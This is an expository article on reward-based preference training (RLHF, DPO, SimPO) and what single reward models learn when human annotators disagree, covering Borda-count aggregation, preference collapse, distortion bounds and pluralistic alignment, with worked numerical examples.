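# Reward-based training for diverse preferences, fairness and personalisation

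## How reward-based training works and where it assumes shared preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which response is better. Developers show people several responses to the same prompt, fit a model that predicts which one they will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with high predicted scores. OpenAI established the method with its InstructGPT models in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known. RLHF usually gives each response one score for everybody, which assumes shared preferences, although the people who supply the judgements often disagree. Researchers have since proposed many methods that drop this assumption. Some serve groups with conflicting preferences, some make a single model fair to all of these groups, and some adapt answers to one person. The wider aim of training AI systems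 to reflect differing human values and preferences is called pluralistic alignment.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly shapes tone, format and other qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, and people are likely to disagree about them.

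### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop worrying. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. Lambert uses responses like these to illustrate style. An annotator who prefers the warmer response marks it as chosen and the brisk one as rejected. A second annotator, who finds sympathy from a machine grating, may do the opposite, and neither has made a mistake.

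In other pairs, one response is simply out of date. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. The training data have the same form for both kinds of pair.

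*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The result is a policy, which is a language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

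In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI fitted a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between that number and a person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

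The left-hand side is the probability that someone prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward would not change it.

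Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The reward model's parameters are the ones that minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The quantity inside the inner brackets is the reward gap, or margin. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the gap is 0. It falls to 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 3.05 if the model scores the rejected response 3 points higher. Training therefore adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

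In the third step the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

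where $D$ now supplies only prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

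The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards responses that score well but read badly. The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that a policy without it would do best by always giving the highest-scoring response, leaving minority preferences unmet.

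The recipe worked. OpenAI's annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

Fitting one model and then training another against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the preference pairs directly, a method known as DPO. They start from the policy that solves the objective above exactly:

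$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it is too expensive to be practical. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ term is identical for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, leaves the DPO loss:

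$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with a ratio of policy probabilities in place of the reward. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied reward gap is $0.1\times\log 4$, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance of preferring the chosen response. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has nonetheless kept its advantage in practice.

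### Where the person drops out

Every reward in these formulas depends only on a prompt and a response, not on the person who made the choice. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, identifies this omission in the pooled likelihood, which drops the annotator index. DPO has the same omission because its probability ratio also depends only on $x$ and $y$.

Putting the person back takes one subscript. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from a population of types of people, and gives each type $i$ its own reward function:

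$$P_i(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)\big)$$

The difficulty lies in estimating $r_i$ when each person has supplied only a handful of comparisons, or when nobody recorded who they were.

Without the subscript, the model can represent disagreement only as randomness in $\sigma$. Most RLHF methods in effect treat disagreement among annotators as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). If 73% of annotators choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker, the best-fitting reward gap is 1, whether every annotator wavers or about three quarters firmly want warmth and the rest firmly do not.

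How much this matters depends on how much annotators differ. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. That small drop is decent evidence that a shared reward captures much of what these annotators wanted. But there were only about 40 of them, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Most comparisons went to only one contractor to save money, so any disagreement on those went unrecorded. Ouyang and colleagues claim alignment only to a specific group, and consider it impossible to align one system to everyone's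 preferences at once.

Some disagreement between annotators doesn't come from different preferences. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-annotated part of a popular Anthropic dataset of preference pairs. They attributed 28% of the disagreement among their annotators to the subjectivity of the question, 29% to different criteria, such as whether a good reply answers directly or asks a follow-up question, and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. These look like real differences between people. But in other pairs both responses were harmful or wrong, and an annotator without a "both are bad" option had to pick one arbitrarily.

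*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations come from people who had no preference until they were asked, and that others reflect no preference at all. The first step is therefore to identify which annotations carry a signal worth aggregating. If this is right, learning a separate reward for each person is not necessarily an improvement, because that reward may accurately reproduce arbitrary choices.

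### Changing the algorithm or changing the feedback

Yeh and colleagues argue for more attention to data, and they divide alignment research into algorithmic-centric and data-centric methods. RLHF has three components: the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Algorithmic-centric methods change the reward model or how the policy is optimised, while data-centric methods change who gives the feedback and how researchers collect and clean it. PRISM, which contains preferences from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, is data-centric. Yeh and colleagues criticise algorithmic work for treating the data as a true record of what people want.

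Within the algorithmic category, Yeh and colleagues distinguish two lines of work. Earlier methods try to widen the gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected responses. For example, the loss for Eurus, a reward model for reasoning tasks, favours a larger gap. Methods in the second line align models with diverse preferences, for fairness and safety, or enable personalisation. Yeh and colleagues list work on multidimensional rewards, overfitting and calibration separately.

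The distinction between methods that increase the reward gap and methods for diverse preferences is useful, but it is drawn in a single sentence, with no test for telling them apart. Increasing the reward gap cannot be the test, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss already falls as the gap widens. A better test is whether a method models disagreement between annotators, as methods for diverse preferences do. A margin loss takes the label as given and trains the model to be more confident in it. If the warm reply is labelled the winner, a larger margin makes the model more confident in warmth, and the annotators who wanted brevity are no better served.

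Algorithmic and data challenges are also not fully separate. Yeh and colleagues class the aggregation of diverse preferences as an algorithmic challenge, and the diversity and representativeness of feedback as a data challenge. In practice, solving the first often depends on solving the second, because researchers cannot fit $r_i$ directly from a dataset that does not record which choices came from the same person or group.

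### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Methods that model disagreement can still have quite different goals. The question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), illustrates the differences well.

One aim is a single policy that several groups can accept. The policy is still $\pi(y\mid x)$, so everyone who asks the same question gets an answer from the same distribution, but the training objective combines the groups' rewards by some welfare rule, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off group. Asked about car-free streets, the policy might favour expansion with exemptions, if drivers and pedestrians can both accept that. Such an answer may satisfy people without describing the range of opinion.

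Another aim is a policy that answers each group or person differently, written $\pi(y\mid x,u)$, where $u$ describes who is asking or which perspective to take. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model steerably pluralistic if its response faithfully reflects the attribute it receives. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, such a model would reason about the streets from that priority. A model can react strongly to a demographic label and still fail this test by producing only a stereotype. When $u$ is one individual, the task is personalisation. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this from pluralism because predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested conditioning models on the preferences of particular groups,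 but cautioned that such models might still affect people outside those groups.

The remaining aim is a model whose answers reflect the spread of views. Under what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep the streets as they are, repeated sampling from the model should give about the same shares. This suits a researcher piloting a survey better than it suits a general assistant, since somebody must first decide which population to match, and the model would express a common but harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity. Under their Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable position, possibly within one response, regardless of how many people hold it. The name comes from the political term for the range of acceptable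 opinion. They also present evidence, some of it from their own experiments, that standard alignment training can reduce distributional pluralism.

A model can meet one aim perfectly and still fail at another. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% exactly, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

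## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model that has no information about who is judging must still rank the responses. When annotators disagree, that ranking resolves the disagreement, even if no developer chose a rule for resolving it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified the rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. The result can differ sharply from a ranking by how much people value each response on average, because each person's vote counts equally however much they care.

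Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model does not receive. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, and random mistakes also count. Instructions can be hidden context too. If a developer pools choices of the more helpful response with choices of the less harmful one, the model's input does not show which criterion an annotator was using.

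### The Borda count theorem

Take a prompt with $m$ possible responses, and let $P(y\succ y')$ be the proportion of choices across the whole population that favour $y$ over $y'$. The Borda count of $y$ is its average win rate against the other responses:

$$B(y)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y')$$

The theorem states that the learned reward $\hat r$ always gives the same order as the Borda count:

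$$\hat r(y_1)>\hat r(y_2)\iff B(y_1)>B(y_2)$$

The proof looks at the point where the training loss reaches its minimum. There, every response satisfies

$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y')$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the win rates that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right-hand side is the sum of $y$'s actual win rates, which is its Borda count multiplied by $m-1$. Training therefore makes each response's predicted total match its actual total, even when no set of rewards could match the win rate for every individual pairing. A response with a higher reward has better predicted odds against every opponent, so it has a higher total and a higher Borda count.

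The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response. Real reward models generalise from limited data, so the match is only approximate. DPO skips the separate reward model but has the same problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that its implied reward also ranks responses by Borda count.

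This is often harmless. A response's utility is the value a person places on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, under a mild condition that normal and uniform noise both satisfy. The rankings can differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses.

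A reward model's ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In a counterexample from the same paper, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. But the reward model scores B highest, because B beats C nine times out of ten and so wins 65% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%.

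### A large benefit for a minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI assistant for American students applying to college. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. The paper gives no utilities, so suppose they are as follows:

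| Response | Low-income users (20%) | High-income users (80%) | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes grant information | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Omits it | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Average utility favours including the grant information. But if all users pick the response they value more, 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. With only two responses, Borda count is the same as majority rule. The reward model learns to score the response without the grant information higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. This fits the data perfectly, and collecting more comparisons from the same population would not change the result.

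The reward gap then determines how the policy behaves. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, the solution to the RLHF objective includes the grant information with probability

$$\pi(\text{include})=\frac{1}{1+4^{1/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. A weight of 1 gives 20%. A weight of 0.1 gives about one in a million. Had the reward been average utility, the gap would have been 1.2 in favour of the information, and a weight of 1 would have given 77%.

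These numbers depend on people always choosing what they value more. If each user instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with the utilities in the table, high-income users pick the grant information 27% of the time because they have little at stake, while low-income users almost never reject it. Omission now wins only 58% of comparisons, and its reward advantage shrinks from 1.39 to 0.34. The reward model still gets the order wrong, but the minority's stronger preference now has some weight because people who care less choose more randomly.

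### Preference collapse

A reward model can describe a divided population accurately and still produce a policy that serves only the majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes preference collapse, in which maximising a single learned reward with an algorithm such as PPO amplifies majority views and makes responses less varied.

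The table below applies the student-aid formula to majorities of different sizes, again with two responses and a reference policy that favours neither. It gives the share of the policy's answers that are the minority's preferred response.

| Minority's share of choices | KL weight 1 | KL weight 0.5 | KL weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.0001% |

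At a weight of 1, the policy reproduces the split in the population. Lower weights exaggerate the split, so at a weight of 0.1, 60–40 becomes 98–2.

Setting the weight to 1 does not always solve the problem, because the proportions also depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy mentions grants only 10% of the time, a policy trained with a weight of 1 mentions them 2.7% of the time instead of 20%.

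Preference collapse is a separate problem from ranking by Borda count. The ranking determines which response scores highest, while the KL weight and reference policy determine how often the model still gives the others. Even a reward equal to average utility would lead the model to give nearly the same answer every time if the KL weight were low. That would be fine for the grant information, which does a lot of good with little downside, but not for a question on which the model should reflect a range of opinion.

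### What comparisons leave out

No algorithm can always recover average utility from these comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations, in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, response B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better than A on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse on average. Half of the choices favour B in each population. An algorithm given only these choices must return the same ranking for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

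Dropping annotators' identities loses information beyond the strength of their preferences. As Halpern and colleagues explain, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same proportions for every pair. Suppose half of the annotators in one population rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, but B is everyone's second choice in the first and the favourite of half the annotators in the second.

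Knowing that two choices came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison from each annotator. They also prove that, even if every type of user labels every pair, a DPO-style loss can converge to the policy with the best average reward only by ignoring the pairs on which types disagree. To use all the data, developers would have to train separate reward models, which costs more.

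Another option is to ask people for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on utilities recovers the average utility. In practice, one person's 10 has to mean the same as another's, and ratings give people a reason to exaggerate.

Average utility is also open to dispute as the target. Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with how that person ranks it among the alternatives, which limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this is a flaw in the student-aid case, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

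Shirali and colleagues defend the average on different grounds. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot detect the shift. The shift does not affect how a weighted average ranks the responses, but it can change which group counts as worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this ambiguity. When comparisons are the only data, this is a strong reason for caution about the max-min objective, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. But a developer with another way to measure how well off each group is could reasonably prefer a different rule.

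### Which responses annotators compare

The theorem assumes that pairs are sampled uniformly, but some responses usually appear in the data more often than others. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to this case, where the Borda count becomes a response's average win rate against the opponents in the dataset. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing which responses are compared, even if people's preferences stay the same.

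Their example has two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO also ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first. Responses 1 and 2 are nearly tied, but response 1 does better against response 3, and at 4% there are just enough of those comparisons to change the order. Even with unlimited data, the ranking would still depend on how often response 3 is sampled.

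Shirali and colleagues also show that Borda count and average reward can favour different answers when applied to real opinions. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used the responses to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda count ranked the third answer on the scale first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group, while average reward favoured "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed Borda's winner. The researchers chose this question as an illustration but found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. Survey answers are not chatbot responses, however.

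### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity from voting theory called distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{average utility of the best possible policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

Both policies must stay within the same KL distance of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, for some population, training delivers half of the available average utility.

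Gölz and colleagues scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and give each person their own Bradley–Terry model. A person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. As in the student-aid example, the randomness is useful because people who barely care choose almost at random and their votes largely cancel out. Borda count has finite distortion with Bradley–Terry choices and no KL limit, whereas its distortion is infinite in the classical theory, where choices are deterministic.

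Some loss remains for every method. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. To put a number on this, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone choosing between their most and least valued responses picks the wrong one 1% of the time. Then $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

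The proof uses an example with one good response among many mediocre ones. Suppose 10% of people value the good response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 90% value the good response at 0 and every other response at about 0.048. The majority's weak preference against the good response then exactly offsets the minority's strong preference for it, so people's choices between any two responses split 50–50. The good response has an average utility of 0.10, compared with 0.043 for each of the others, but the data doesn't distinguish it from them, so a method can find it only by luck.

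Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method that uses no reward model, achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches for a policy that no rival within the KL limit can beat in more than half of comparisons. The method's distortion never exceeds the bound above, whichever pairs annotators see and however tight the KL limit. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion at $\kappa=4.6$ is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$.

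The exponential case again comes from an unrepresentative set of comparisons. Suppose one response, C, appears in nearly every comparison, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how each fares against C. A large majority mildly prefers A to B, while a tiny minority loves B, and B does slightly better against C. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, so it moves towards B, which has a higher reward than A. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

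It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline, where the reference model itself generates the responses that annotators compare. The mismatch behind the exponential result is then absent, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case. The mismatch is more plausible for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

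Measured losses can be far smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured utility on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which uses information about each user's groups, reduced it to 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite that the policy can choose. Preferences over four coffees are much simpler than preferences over chatbot answers, so these figures are encouraging but don't show how much utility RLHF loses.

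### Is one reward for everyone impossible?

Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. It compares a reward model trained on everyone's choices with one trained on a single group $u$. Write $\phi^*$ and $\phi_u^*$ for the parameters of the two models. Then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, $D$ bounds the size of the features the reward model computes from the text, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For example, if 90% of one group and 30% of the other pick a response, $\epsilon$ is 0.6.

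The student-aid example shows why the bound has this form. The pooled model predicts that 20% of users will choose the grant information. This is off by 80 percentage points for low-income users, who make up a fifth of the data, and by 20 points for everyone else. Because the logistic function has a limited slope, an error in the predicted probability means there is a corresponding error in the reward.

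The second bound concerns the trained policy. The alignment gap is the difference between the best score a policy could achieve on the group's own RLHF objective and the score of the policy trained on the pooled reward:

$$\text{alignment gap}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L$ is a constant from the proof. The guaranteed gap is larger for small and distinctive groups, and when the KL weight $\beta$ is low. The exact rate may be wrong, because the proof sketch squares the reward mismatch, which would make the bound quadratic in $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ instead of linear. The conclusion that smaller and more distinctive groups fare worse would hold in both cases.

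Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 imitate two groups of users with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two. The model's accuracy on each group was as follows:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

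Most of the harm had already occurred when the majority outnumbered the minority two to one. At that ratio, the model did slightly worse than chance on the minority's preferences. Real groups may overlap more than simulated ones, so the drop in accuracy could be smaller with human annotators.

"Impossibility" is accurate only for the narrow claim that no single reward can reproduce the preferences of groups that disagree, which is close to true by definition. The theorem does not rule out a single policy that everyone could accept, because the alignment gap compares each group's outcome with that of a policy made for that group alone, a standard that any compromise fails to meet.

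Compromise was possible in their own experiments. In one, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF on GPT-2 produced positive reviews that were too long. But neither group cared much about the other's criterion, and max-min RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In other tests, single-reward training on equal numbers from both groups beat the original model for each group, with win rates between 52% and 56%. Those margins are weak evidence because GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts, but they don't suggest that either group had to end up worse off.

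Sometimes there is no good compromise. Brodkey and colleagues give the case of two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users alike averages 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can average 1.

Even when a compromise exists, a single reward model may not find it. Suppose the college assistant could add one line about grants at the end of its answer, which low-income users value at 9 and high-income users at 0.9. Its average utility is 2.52, higher than that of either original response. If everyone always picks what they value more, the reward model ranks omission first, because 80% of users prefer it to both alternatives. If users follow the Bradley–Terry model, it ranks the one-line version first. High-income users choose that version over omission 48% of the time, and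 it wins 60% of its comparisons overall, while omission wins 50%. The outcome therefore depends on whether annotators choose more randomly when they care less.

Borda count can also favour a compromise that average utility would reject. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One type values a long summary at 4, another values a short one at 4, and everyone values a medium one at 1. All other values are 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but DPO ranks the medium one first. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off group would also choose the medium summary, because either alternative gives two of the three types nothing.

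### Incentives to misreport preferences

Voters can sometimes gain under Borda count by lying about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives annotators a way to manipulate a reward model. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins 80% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward. Now suppose the minority claims to prefer C whenever it compares A with C. A's win rate falls to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so B gets the highest reward.

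The majority could retaliate by claiming to prefer C to B. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The reward model scores A highest again, but it now scores C, the response everyone liked least, above B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues base this concern on voting theory rather than on observed manipulation. To exploit the rule, annotators need to know which responses are in contention and roughly how others will choose. With only two responses, lying just adds a vote for the one the annotator likes less. Contractors working through thousands of unrelated prompts have little reason to try, whereas users rating a product's responses on a politically contested topic might have a motive and be numerous enough to affect the result.

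A developer could also use a different voting rule, such as Copeland's, which counts how many opponents each response beats by a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the same comparison data are enough to apply it. In the example, A still beats both B and C by 60% to 40% after the minority lies, so that manipulation fails. But Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority and the strength of people's preferences, and it would leave out the grant information too.

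## What widening the reward gap changes and what it leaves alone

Changing the voting rule can change what a model learns from people who disagree, but much of the research on preference training keeps the votes as they are and changes how far training separates the chosen response from the rejected one. Raheja and Pochhi write several of these methods as functions of one quantity $z$, the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling as the gap grows. A hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, stops falling once the gap reaches 1. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises $(z-1)^2$, which rises again when the gap exceeds 1.

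### Four ways to require a larger gap

SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss to calibrate a language model, so that better responses are also more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give its loss for one preference pair as

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The target margin $\delta$ is the gap that the loss requires. If $\delta=1$, the hinge term has no further effect once the chosen response is $e\approx2.7$ times as probable as the rejected one. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

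SimPO addresses a mismatch in DPO, whose implied reward compares the policy with the reference policy. When a model generates text, only its own probabilities matter. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They therefore use that average as the reward, and subtract a fixed margin $\gamma$ from the gap:

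$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by it corrects for the lower total probability of longer texts. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the gap reaches the margin when the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities is 1.65 times that of the rejected response's. The loss is still 0.69 at that point, so training continues to widen the gap.

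Meng and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn. These are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a correction for length:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO with no length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

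The margin added 4.7 points in one setting and 1.2 in the other, much less than length normalisation. Increasing the margin kept improving the model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also tended to make the chosen responses less probable. The margin is also awkward to choose, because the same value means different things on datasets with different typical gaps. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes a relative margin that developers can set from the gaps present before training.

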